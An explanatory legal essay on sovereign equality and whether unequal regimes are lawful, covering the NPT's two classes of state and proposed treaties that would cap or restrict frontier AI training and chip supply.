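# Sovereign equality and the legality of unequal arms-control regimes

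## What does sovereign equality require?

Sovereign equality is the principle of international law that no state is legally subordinate to another. It applies to Nauru and the United States alike, and governments have written it into the founding treaties of the United Nations (UN) and most other major international organisations. International law also contains many arrangements that treat states differently. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), five states may keep nuclear weapons and all other parties renounce them. Five states hold permanent seats and a veto on the UN Security Council. A two-tier regime is an arrangement that lets some states do what it forbids or denies to others, and a treaty reserving the most advanced artificial intelligence for a few countries would be one. Whether such a regime is lawful depends first on what equality requires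 of states, and lawyers disagreed about that well before the UN existed.

### Where the rules come from

International law has no legislature, so states make most of it themselves, through treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that have joined it and, as a rule, no others. Custom arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. It binds states whether or not they have signed anything, though a state that objected openly and persistently while a custom was forming can usually stay outside it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (the Vienna Convention) sets out when treaties bind, when they are invalid and when they end.

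A small class of rules, called peremptory norms or *jus cogens*, ranks above ordinary treaties and custom. The community of states as a whole accepts that states may not depart from these rules, even by agreement, and that only a later rule of the same rank can change them. The bans on aggression, genocide and slavery are the usual examples. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm at the time states conclude it.

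The International Court of Justice (ICJ) decides disputes between states, but only where they have consented to its jurisdiction. Its judgments bind only the parties to the case, though lawyers treat its rulings on general international law as very strong evidence of what that law is. The fifteen-member Security Council can make decisions on peace and security that bind every UN member. The General Assembly, where each member has one vote, can mostly only make recommendations.

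### The Charter and the 1970 Declaration

Under Article 2(1) of the 1945 United Nations Charter, the organisation "is based on the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members". The Charter does not define the phrase.

The standard definition came twenty-five years later, in the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970), which lawyers call the Friendly Relations Declaration. It attributes "equal rights and duties" to all states, whatever their economic, social or political differences, and then breaks sovereign equality into six elements:

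- (a) states are juridically equal;
- (b) each state has the rights that go with full sovereignty;
- (c) each must respect the personality of the others, meaning their existence as separate legal persons;
- (d) a state's territorial integrity and political independence are inviolable;
- (e) each may freely choose and develop its own political, social, economic and cultural systems;
- (f) each must carry out its international obligations fully and in good faith, and live in peace with the rest.

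The list does not include equal votes, equal weapons or equal access to technology. Element (f) can even count against a state that complains of unequal treatment, because a state that has validly promised to forgo a weapon must keep that promise like any other state.

The Declaration is a resolution, so it does not bind states as a treaty does. However, the Assembly adopted it without a vote, and in 1986 the International Court of Justice treated some of its contents as customary international law, giving the bans on force and intervention as examples. The six elements were not among those examples.

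### Three senses of equality

In *Great powers and outlaw states*, the international lawyer Gerry Simpson (2004) distinguished formal, legislative and existential equality. Formal equality is equality before the law, meaning that a court applies the same rules to each state and each can assert whatever rights it has. Legislative equality is an equal say in making the law. Existential equality is the right to exist as a state and to choose one's own system of government. In the 1970 list, element (a) is formal and elements (d) and (e) are existential, but no element clearly corresponds to legislative equality.

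Suppose three coastal states set up a fisheries commission by treaty. Votes follow fleet size, so the largest state has six and the other two have two each, and a simple majority fixes the yearly catch limits. Any of the three can take any other to a tribunal for overfishing, and the tribunal applies the limits in the same way to all three, so the states keep their formal equality. They lose legislative equality, because the largest state can set the limits even if both of the others vote against it.

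Viola, Snidal and Zürn (2015) point out in *Sovereign (In)equality in the Evolution of the International System* that every member of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has a voice, but the weight of its vote varies greatly with its material power. They add that equality before the law allows laws that favour some states in their effects, provided that judges apply them consistently.

In the fisheries example, though, all three states had the same legal power to refuse the treaty that gave them unequal votes. A defence of two-tier regimes by consent has to rest on that equal power to refuse. Its practical value is a separate question. Viola and colleagues argue that stronger states, needing cooperation less, can usually shape the procedural rules in their own favour before anyone signs.

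### The formal and the substantive reading

On the formal reading, sovereign equality guarantees states equal standing and an equal capacity to hold rights, even if the rights they hold differ. Its classic source is the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, who argued in 1758 that nations are as equal by nature as persons are, because they are composed of free persons. "A dwarf is as much a man as a giant", he wrote, and a small republic is as sovereign as a great kingdom. Vattel knew that diplomats observed ranks and precedence, as Koskenniemi and Kari (2020) note in *Sovereign Equality*, a history of the principle, but he did not think this affected the legal equality of their nations.

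In 1944, while the Allies were planning the UN, the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen defined the idea more exactly. He held that states are equal in their capacity for rights and duties, meaning that states in the same conditions have the same rights and duties. He saw no conflict between this equality and strong institutions. He proposed an organisation centred on a court whose jurisdiction no member could refuse, and warned that without such a court the peace would be a short armistice before another world war. Juliane Kokott takes a similar view in an encyclopedia entry used by the UN Watercourses Convention's online guide *Sovereign equality*. In this view, sovereign equality guarantees neither political nor economic equality and amounts to an "equality of chances".

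Kelsen's definition requires little. A rule that lets any great power keep a certain weapon would satisfy it, because a small state would come under the same rule if it ever became a great power. Critics have long objected to this kind of equality. In *Sovereign equality today* (Oxford University Press, 2015), Umut Özsu grants that the principle has hidden real inequality behind a purely notional equality, but he still defends it because it has often given weaker states some protection against aggression and intervention.

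Koskenniemi and Kari offer a further reason why lawyers keep returning to the formal standard. Domestic law can tax the rich at a higher rate because citizens share some idea of what binds them together and which differences between them matter. States share very little of this understanding. A rule that depends only on whether an entity is a state requires no judgement about who deserves what, which is useful when states trust no one to make that judgement. The drawback is that the rule treats states alike even when their situations are different.

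The substantive reading looks at the rights, burdens and opportunities that states end up with. Its main advocates were the states that emerged from colonial rule after 1945, most of which had taken no part in drafting the Charter. When a UN committee began work on the Friendly Relations Declaration in 1964, it had three drafts on sovereign equality: a Western one from Britain, a socialist one from Czechoslovakia, and one from Ghana, India, Mexico and Yugoslavia. Western delegates wanted to restate what governments had agreed in 1945, while the developing countries wanted to develop the principle in light of decolonisation. Above all, they wanted to add a state's right to dispose freely of its natural wealth, which would have supported the nationalisation of foreign companies. The Algerian jurist Mohammed Bedjaoui later described the aim as having sovereign equality "formulated afresh" to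 restore states' economic independence.

The Declaration's phrase "equal rights and duties" is the best textual support for the substantive reading, and taken literally it would rule out every two-tier regime. But "equal rights" cannot mean identical rights, because the Declaration also preserves the Charter and members' rights and duties under it, and the Charter gives five states rights that the others lack. The Declaration's passage on settling disputes supports the same conclusion, since it provides that accepting a procedure to which states have freely agreed is not incompatible with sovereign equality. On this view, a state seems to exercise its equality when it freely accepts limits.

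Before the San Francisco conference of 1945, several smaller governments attacked the great powers' plan for the Security Council as contrary to equality. The Netherlands complained that the plan asked small states to "perpetuate and legalise" their inferiority. Turkey wanted the General Assembly to have the final say on peace and security. These objections show that these governments took equality to mean more than access to a court. But the leading powers would not join the United Nations without special status, as Koskenniemi and Kari recount, and the others reluctantly accepted it. Lawyers read a treaty clause in light of the clauses around it, and reading Article 2(1) to condemn the Council's composition would make the Charter contradict itself.

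In the later drafting, the committee reached a consensus text at its first session that relied heavily on a definition from San Francisco. The only substantive addition was element (e), the free choice of political and economic system. The clause on natural wealth failed because delegates agreed in principle that it was desirable but did not agree on its wording. Proposals for equal participation in international institutions and multilateral treaties, and for a ban on discrimination within the UN system, also failed. Some Western delegates supported substantive equality in the abstract, so these failures do not show that states rejected it outright. But the attempts to add it suggest that its supporters did not find it in the existing text.

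The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a political agreement between the Cold War blocs, lists under sovereign equality the right "to be or not to be a party" to treaties and the right to belong or not to belong to international organisations. These rights support a state's freedom to stay out of a two-tier treaty, but they do not entitle any state to join in the upper tier.

The formal reading therefore fits the law better, although it leaves the developing countries' complaint largely unanswered. These countries made their gains mostly through particular agreements. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea put large maritime areas under the jurisdiction of coastal states, and trade rules allow preferential treatment for poorer countries. Those trade preferences are also unequal, though they favour the weak, and a strict rule of identical rights would prohibit them too. Without a treaty, judges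 have been unwilling to adjust the law to wealth. In a 1982 dispute between Tunisia and Libya over the continental shelf, the ICJ refused to weigh the parties' economic positions, because "a country might be poor today and become rich tomorrow".

### The baseline for weapons

The leading statement on equality and armaments comes from the ICJ's 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States. The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and had mined the country's ports. American officials justified this partly by citing Nicaragua's military build-up, which they considered excessive and proof of aggressive intent.

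In paragraph 269 of its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice declined to assess whether Nicaragua's military build-up was excessive. It held that international law limits the level of a sovereign state's armaments only through rules that the state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise", and that this principle is "valid for all States without exception". The Court had reasoned in the same way about ideology and alliances a few paragraphs earlier, finding that customary law did not forbid Nicaragua to adopt a particular doctrine or to coordinate its foreign policy with another state's.

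The passage is in the judgment's section on customary law, so it describes the position of states in general, not only those two parties. Its weight calls for some caution because the judges heard no serious argument on the other side. The United States had withdrawn before the hearings on the merits and had never pleaded the build-up as a legal justification separate from self-defence.

The baseline is symmetrical, since neither Nicaragua nor the United States has a ceiling on its arsenal until it accepts one. The paragraph does not require the accepted ceilings to be the same. A two-tier regime can therefore arise lawfully if some states accept limits that others do not, and a state that accepts no limits remains unbound.

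The words "or otherwise" are harder to interpret, but they must cover more than treaties, and a binding unilateral promise is the clearest candidate. In the same judgment, the Court looked for any instrument, unilateral or mutual, by which Nicaragua had legally committed itself to hold elections. It found none, but it would have had no reason to look for a unilateral one if a state could not bind itself alone.

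Acceptance is less clear for customary rules. If most states came to regard a weapon as unlawful, a government that had kept silent would not have accepted the rule on a strict reading of paragraph 269, because the Court referred to acceptance by "the State concerned". The ordinary doctrine of custom, however, usually treats silence as acceptance. A Security Council decision that orders a state to disarm rests on indirect acceptance, since UN members agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. A peremptory norm against possessing a weapon would fit the Court's formula badly, because such norms bind a state whether or not it agrees.

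The paragraph also concerns only how many weapons a state may have, not their use or any duty to supply them, so it gives a state that is free to possess a technology no right to receive it from others. Nor did the Court discuss civilian or dual-use technology such as computing chips. The usual starting point for such technology is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the ICJ's predecessor held that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed. Roth (2013), in *Sovereign Equality and Non-Liberal Regimes*, calls that formula substantially misleading even in its own day, but still a workable place to begin. If so, a state needs no permission to develop advanced AI, and anyone who asserts a prohibition must identify the rule that imposes it.

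### Is sovereign equality itself a peremptory norm?

The argument so far assumes that a state can agree to hold fewer rights than its neighbours. That assumption might be wrong if sovereign equality were a peremptory norm, because states cannot override such a norm by agreement.

There is little authority for treating sovereign equality as a peremptory norm. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, left it off the illustrative list of eight such norms it adopted in 2022. The list does include the ban on aggression and the right of self-determination, which protect much of what elements (d) and (e) cover. Some governments have wanted to go further. Roth recalls that, in the deliberations leading to the Vienna Convention, Ecuador's representative proposed both non-intervention in domestic affairs and respect for human rights as peremptory norms,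 though the two can conflict.

If sovereign equality in its substantive sense were a peremptory norm, it would endanger the NPT, the IMF's weighted voting, trade preferences for poor countries and the UN Charter itself. Hardly any government could want that result, and a norm of this rank exists only if states as a whole accept it. The Declaration also makes it harder to argue that states cannot trade away equal rights. In it, the UN General Assembly recognised that a people may exercise self-determination by freely choosing integration with an existing independent state. The passage was written with colonies in mind, but if a people may lawfully decide to have no state of its own, it is difficult to see why a state could not give up one category of weapon.

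Sovereign equality is a more plausible peremptory norm in its formal sense, but it would then put far fewer treaties at risk. A treaty that distributes rights unevenly does not change any party's legal standing. The norm would threaten only treaties that place one state under another's authority, for instance by giving an outside power a standing right to intervene by force.

Cyprus is the closest thing to a test case. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, concluded as the island became independent, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved a right to act to restore its constitutional order. The Cypriot government objected early on. One scholar whom Roth cites asked whether the treaty was void because a state cannot give up its sovereignty by contract and still keep it. In 1965 the General Assembly indirectly condemned the arrangement by 47 votes to 5, with 54 abstentions.

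## What would a regime denying frontier AI to most states look like?

No treaty yet restricts who may build the most advanced AI, and the proposals differ in how far they would depart from equality. Some would bind every party to the same limit. Others would reserve the most powerful systems for a short list of countries, or stop selling other countries the chips to build them. At least one would also give two governments a say over work inside everyone else's data centres, which resembles the Cyprus guarantee more than an ordinary unequal bargain does.

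### Frontier AI and its chips

Frontier AI means the largest and most capable general-purpose models of the day. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on data and adjusting the model's internal settings to improve its answers. Training compute is the total number of these operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024).

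Most proposals limit compute, and they do so by controlling chips. Limiting what a model can do would be more direct, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips and that the Taiwanese firm TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced processors inside them. Belfield finds this supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use item that the main nuclear supplier states control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in chip production have only one to three.

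Compute becomes a worse measure of ability over time because better methods have cut the compute needed for a given level of ability roughly threefold each year. A fixed limit therefore allows more capable systems each year unless someone has the power to lower it. Much of the inequality in the proposals comes from who would hold that power.

### The same limit for every party

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think that AI far beyond human ability could well wipe out humanity. Their agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for every party, including the United States and China. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, an Nvidia chip, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a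 week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The ban would affect the leading developers first, since training GPT-4 already took about twenty times the limit, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead among the drawbacks.

The voting rules are far less equal than the limit. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at the start. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body beneath it. Any run that requires approval, in any country, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The two countries would check each other's runs, but no third country would have that power over them. As drafted, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site would also require consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their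 own territory, but no other party could.

The Council would also control the 10²⁴ threshold. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately for thirty days, but the change would last longer only with the Council's approval. A state that had accepted the original threshold might then be bound by a lower one chosen by two other governments, having consented only to the procedure for changing it.

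Scher and colleagues argue that the small Council reflects geopolitical reality and that an agreement is easier to adjust when few parties have to agree. They leave room for the Council to add members, and its members would pay the regular budget. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds but gives each party one vote in a conference that sets overall policy. The conference would elect ten of the fifteen members of an executive council, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other five seats, without a veto. Most decisions would take a simple majority. The drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law".

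States with equal votes could still have unequal access to AI models. Neither draft would make developers delete models they have already trained, so companies in the leading countries could keep running theirs. Scher and colleagues put the number of models above the 10²⁴ threshold at 50 to 100 by mid-2025. Developers have released many of these models openly, which narrows the gap, but the website's draft gives other parties no right to the rest without the owner's permission.

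Enforcement would be equal in form but not in practice. Both drafts would let any party take "Protective Actions", up to military strikes, against a state building superintelligence, whether or not that state has joined. Leaving aside whether such strikes would be legal, very few parties could carry them out against the United States or China. Both drafts would also create a presumption against selling AI chips to states that don't join.

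In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) proposes a much less restrictive regime with three layers. The first is a binding core that would deal only with loss of control over frontier systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. It would apply to systems that exceed a threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP and are also far more capable than earlier ones, whoever built them. The second layer is voluntary technical cooperation, and the third leaves everything else to individual states. UN members would negotiate the core in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum, and a UN scientific panel would review the threshold. Stauffacher does not assign any body to enforce the core.

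He is more concerned with access. He argues that most states will reject any binding regime if the leading countries seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". He would therefore pair the core with open models, shared regional computing and development money. He also warns that much of the Global South thinks the NPT's comparable promise to share peaceful technology has fallen short.

### Frontier AI for a few

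A regime can also name the states that may develop frontier AI. The idea of a single authorised developer dates to at least 2023, when *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposed one international facility as the only institution allowed to train models above a set level of compute. All member countries would have shared the benefits.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) names nine countries that would found a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. They are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are included for their place in the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, could buy in as lesser members. Members would need the project's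 approval for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in Scher and colleagues' agreement.

Votes would be allocated by investment. The United States would hold 52 per cent, enough to settle ordinary business alone, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include whether to release a model, whether to turn away a would-be member, and whether a non-member is "in good standing". The United States could block any major decision, and the nine founders together, with 67 per cent, would have just enough votes to pass one without any non-founder.

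Non-members in good standing would need permission to train above the threshold. In return, they would get paid access to the project's models, a share of its profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that lost this status would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything. The note is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

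### Withholding the chips

Under Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", the states that make advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them would agree not to export large quantities to any country outside a system of safeguards. The excluded states would not need to sign anything. A proposed International AI Agency would shape the safeguards and help check compliance, and the exporters would enforce them by refusing to sell. A country that began complying with the safeguards could buy again. The agreement would build on the chip export controls that the United States and several allies already have.

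Only a small group would have to take part, because the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks an agency without China is more likely than one with it. He accepts that critics could accuse the agreement of creating the same unfair divide as the NPT, and expects that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. His main reply is that export controls will continue anyway, and that his version at least offers excluded countries a way back in. This is a fair policy point, but it does not settle whether the suppliers have a right to refuse.

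### Where diplomacy stands

Official diplomacy is still far from all this. On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue these proposals.

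Common baselines would fit better with a single limit for all states than with a list of privileged ones. The summit's host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, went further and said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Her government seems unlikely to sign a treaty like Forethought's.

Two weeks earlier, on 9 November, a group of governments and companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The copy published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine states, including France, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither the United States nor China is on the list. The signatories promise common evaluation methods and reports of serious incidents, and the developers also promise the means to shut a model down. The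 Call is a political declaration that does not limit compute or divide states into classes. The French group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

### Three models and one country

For legal purposes the proposals reduce to three models:

- An equal cap is a treaty that puts the same limit on every party, including the leading developers. Scher and colleagues' 10²⁴ FLOP is the working example, with or without their two-member Council.
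- A licensed-developer treaty lets named states develop frontier AI and has the other parties renounce it. This model is constructed for analysis. It takes Forethought's privileged founders, closes the list, and turns the outsiders' abstention from a condition of trade into a treaty promise.
- Supplier denial is the withholding of chips, models or services by the states that control them, without a treaty with the states denied. Belfield's agreement is the closest published version.

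A real regime could combine these designs. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would apply an equal cap to its parties and supplier denial to everyone else, so a legal argument that justifies one part may not justify the other.

To see how the regime models differ in law, imagine a middle power called Marenia. It belongs to the UN, has no permanent seat on the Security Council and has signed no treaty on AI. Its data centres hold 20,000 H100s, all bought abroad. Its companies adapt other people's AI models but have never trained a frontier model. Marenia still has enough chips to break the strictest limit. If they all worked together at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours, though 10²⁷ would take more than a year and a half.

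Under an equal cap, Marenia and the United States would both give up training runs that they could start tomorrow. Marenia would also have to declare its data centres and admit inspectors. The draft it had joined would determine whether it could vote on later changes to the limit.

Under a licensed-developer treaty, Marenia would promise to stay below a threshold that the states named in the treaty could cross, in return for access to their models. It could be giving up more than its present industry suggests, because it would lose its place in any joint effort by other countries to build frontier models. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that countries outside the two AI superpowers could probably pool enough computing power to produce such models within a few years, though they would need much more investment to keep up. It adds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI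 researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

Supplier denial would impose no new obligation on Marenia. On the *Lotus* approach, it would remain free to train whatever its existing chips allowed and to try to make chips of its own. But new chips overtake old ones within a few years, sometimes within months, so without further imports Marenia would soon be unable to compete at the frontier.

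## How does the Non-Proliferation Treaty justify two classes of state?

A licensed-developer treaty would copy the basic structure of the NPT, which has divided its members into two classes since it came into force in 1970. Of its 191 parties, only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons. Governments have defended this division on the grounds that every party agreed to it, every party got something in return, and the inequality was supposed to be temporary. Consent is the main legal justification. The promise that the inequality would end is much weaker, mostly because of how the negotiators worded it.

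### The terms

Article IX(3) of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the official text published by the UN's disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so by then, most recently China in 1964. The clause names no states, so formally the same test applies to all of them, but no state can newly meet it now that the date has passed. India, which has denounced the division as "nuclear apartheid", exploded its first device in 1974 and could join only as a non-nuclear state. Unlike a rule that would satisfy Kelsen, the clause does not allow a state to qualify by becoming a great power later. The other parties could not easily change the date, because Article VIII requires the votes of all five nuclear-weapon states for an amendment.

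Articles I and II set different duties for the two classes. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any non-nuclear state make them. The non-nuclear states promise not to make, receive or otherwise acquire them. No article gives the five a right to their weapons, but they have not promised to give them up by any date. They therefore keep the freedom that every state has, under the ICJ's Nicaragua ruling, until it accepts a limit.

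Article III requires only the non-nuclear parties to accept safeguards (accounting and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA) on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It also bars every party from supplying a non-nuclear state with such material, or the specialised equipment for making it, unless safeguards cover the material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group later built on this rule.

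Article IV preserves every party's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, without discrimination, provided that the party complies with Articles I and II. The parties also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information, though the article sets no quantity, price or deadline.

Under Article VI, each party, nuclear or not, undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would also cover conventional forces. The article lists no steps and sets no deadline.

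### Consent and exchange

The idea of a bargain predates the treaty. On 19 November 1965, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2028, catalogued as the United Nations' *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1966). The Assembly called for "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers, and for a treaty that would be a step towards disarmament. By asking for balanced rather than identical duties, it accepted from the start that there would be two classes of state.

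Two weeks earlier, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1372nd Meeting* (1965), a delegate had told the Assembly's disarmament committee that any treaty would have to rest "from the outset" on agreement between the nuclear powers, with due consideration for other states' views. The negotiation roughly followed that pattern. An Arms Control Association book review recounts that the nuclear powers' original drafts dealt only with non-proliferation, and that the commitments on peaceful use and disarmament came after non-nuclear states joined the talks. When the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in August 1967, disarmament was still only in the preamble. Mexico then proposed a binding duty to negotiate on specific measures, including a test ban and an end to weapons production. The final Article VI kept the duty to negotiate but omitted the specific measures.

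Harries (2015), in *Disarmament as Politics*, attributes the treaty's vague wording on disarmament to the non-nuclear states' own interests. They expected the treaty to last only if disarmament progressed. But each also gained security from its neighbours' promises not to build nuclear weapons, and they were unwilling to risk those promises by making them depend on particular disarmament steps.

In June 1968 the General Assembly voted to commend the treaty. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, and 21 states abstained, including India, Brazil and France, according to the IAEA's published list. Each government then decided for itself whether to join. Cuba joined in 2002, but India, Israel and Pakistan never have, so Article II does not bind them. This fits the Nicaragua baseline, under which only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments, and makes consent the strongest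 of the three justifications.

International law lets a state bind itself by a promise for which it gets little or nothing in return, so the treaty's validity depends less on exchange than political speeches suggest. What the parties exchanged matters more when lawyers interpret the treaty or decide how serious a breach is. Daniel Joyner, an American law professor, reads the NPT as a quid pro quo contract with three equal purposes: non-proliferation, peaceful use and disarmament. Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, disputed that reading at a debate hosted by Carnegie (2011). If Joyner is right, failure to disarm undermines a core purpose of the treaty and is more serious than it would be if non-proliferation were the central purpose.

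### The 25-year term

Article X(2) required a conference 25 years after the treaty came into force. A majority of the parties would then decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

The treaty's original fixed term is the best textual evidence that the arrangement was temporary, but it did not limit how long the five nuclear-weapon states could keep their arsenals. Had the treaty expired, the five would have kept their weapons, and the non-nuclear states would only have regained the freedom to build their own. The term was useful to the non-nuclear states mainly as leverage, because the five needed their votes to extend the treaty in 1995.

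By then, a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension had 111 sponsors, a majority of the treaty's parties. Indonesia and thirteen other states proposed an alternative that Malaysia described as a 25-year rolling period. Malaysia argued that this would in effect continue the treaty indefinitely while giving the parties a legal basis for reviewing the five nuclear-weapon states' compliance with Article VI.

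The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, avoided a vote. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), he noted that a majority supported extension, then asked whether anyone objected to adopting three decisions together. Nobody did, but several delegations expressed disagreement immediately afterwards. Malaysia would have preferred a secret ballot and warned that indefinite extension gave the five nuclear-weapon states a "carte blanche". Nigeria argued that the extension removed the urge to negotiate quickly. Egypt did not support permanent duties for Arab states while Israel stayed outside the treaty.

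Governments that opposed the majority's decision on the NPT's duration were still bound by it, because they had agreed when they joined that a majority would decide. Their consent was valid, but it was consent to a procedure, as it would be for states joining an AI treaty with an adjustable threshold.

In exchange for the treaty's permanent extension, the parties adopted a stronger review process and a set of disarmament objectives, which included finishing a treaty against nuclear tests by September 1996. They also adopted a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes all this as a package deal. Iran's delegate went further and called the extension "conditional".

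The wording of the decision to extend the treaty does not make the extension conditional on the conference's other decisions. The draft decision that the conference adopted (United Nations, 1995) mentions them only in the preamble, where the parties are "emphasizing" them, and its operative sentence provides that the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely". When the Arab League later threatened to reassess the extension, BASIC's *Is UK disarmament quite so irrelevant?* noted that how the League could do so "remained a mystery".

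The treaty's indefinite extension did not give the five nuclear-weapon states a permanent right to their weapons. China, one of the five, told the conference that no one should interpret the extension as perpetuating their "prerogative" to possess nuclear weapons. Algeria recorded similar assurances from the main nuclear powers. A lawyer can cite such statements against a claim that the NPT legitimises the five's arsenals for ever, but they set no deadline for eliminating those arsenals.

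### Must the negotiations succeed?

After 1995, the argument that the inequality was temporary rested almost entirely on Article VI. In 1996 the ICJ gave that article the strongest reading it has received from any court.

The General Assembly asked the ICJ for an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the main answer, and the president's casting vote decided it. They were unanimous on disarmament, which the Assembly had not asked about. According to the ICJ (1996), Article VI obliges states "to achieve a precise result", nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, by negotiating in good faith. They must therefore conclude the negotiations as well as pursue them.

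John Burroughs of the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, a disarmament group, defends this reading. He accepts that an ordinary duty to negotiate does not require agreement, but argues that the elimination of nuclear weapons is a stated objective of the NPT, and that the treaty's structure leads from stopping the spread of weapons to ending the arms race and then to disarmament. In a July 2026 speech, *Remarks of John Burroughs* (Burroughs, 2026), he added that nuclear disarmament does not have to wait for general disarmament. Russia came close to asserting the opposite at that year's NPT conference. Burroughs also infers from the Court's reasoning that the duty extends to nuclear-armed states outside the treaty. This inference is weaker, since the Court did not say so expressly and Vice-President Stephen Schwebel wrote at the time that such a holding would be dubious because no one had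 argued for it.

Ford (2010) takes the opposite view in *Ford Responds to David Lowry*, arguing that Article VI does not even make negotiations compulsory, since the parties need only "pursue" them. The drafting history supports him, because negotiators considered specific measures and left them out, and the duty falls on every party, although most have no nuclear weapons to negotiate away. The International Court of Justice's opinion is also advisory, so it does not bind states. The American government has cited an 85 per cent cut in its stockpile from the Cold War peak as evidence of good faith (Arms Control Association, *The Role of Negotiation in International Arms Control Law*).

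The two readings give the same answer in many cases. Even on the ICJ's reading, the result has to come from negotiation, which no state can complete alone, so a court would be unlikely to find Britain in breach only because Russia refused to disarm. A flat refusal to talk would breach the duty on Ford's reading as well. Koplow (1993) argued in *Parsing Good Faith* that the United States had broken Article VI just by refusing to pursue a test-ban treaty. The readings differ when sincere talks go on for decades and produce nothing, because the parties have then done what they promised on Ford's reading but not yet on the Court's.

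Ford's reading fits the treaty's wording and negotiating record better. The Court's reading, which all fourteen judges supported, gives more effect to the bargain. But the Court did not explain how to divide responsibility for a failure that several states have caused together.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties review the treaty about every five years. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed outcome, like those of 2015 and 2022. Much of the final dispute was about one sentence in the draft: "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." According to diplomats cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the American delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected this language and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded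 nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not submit the text for adoption.

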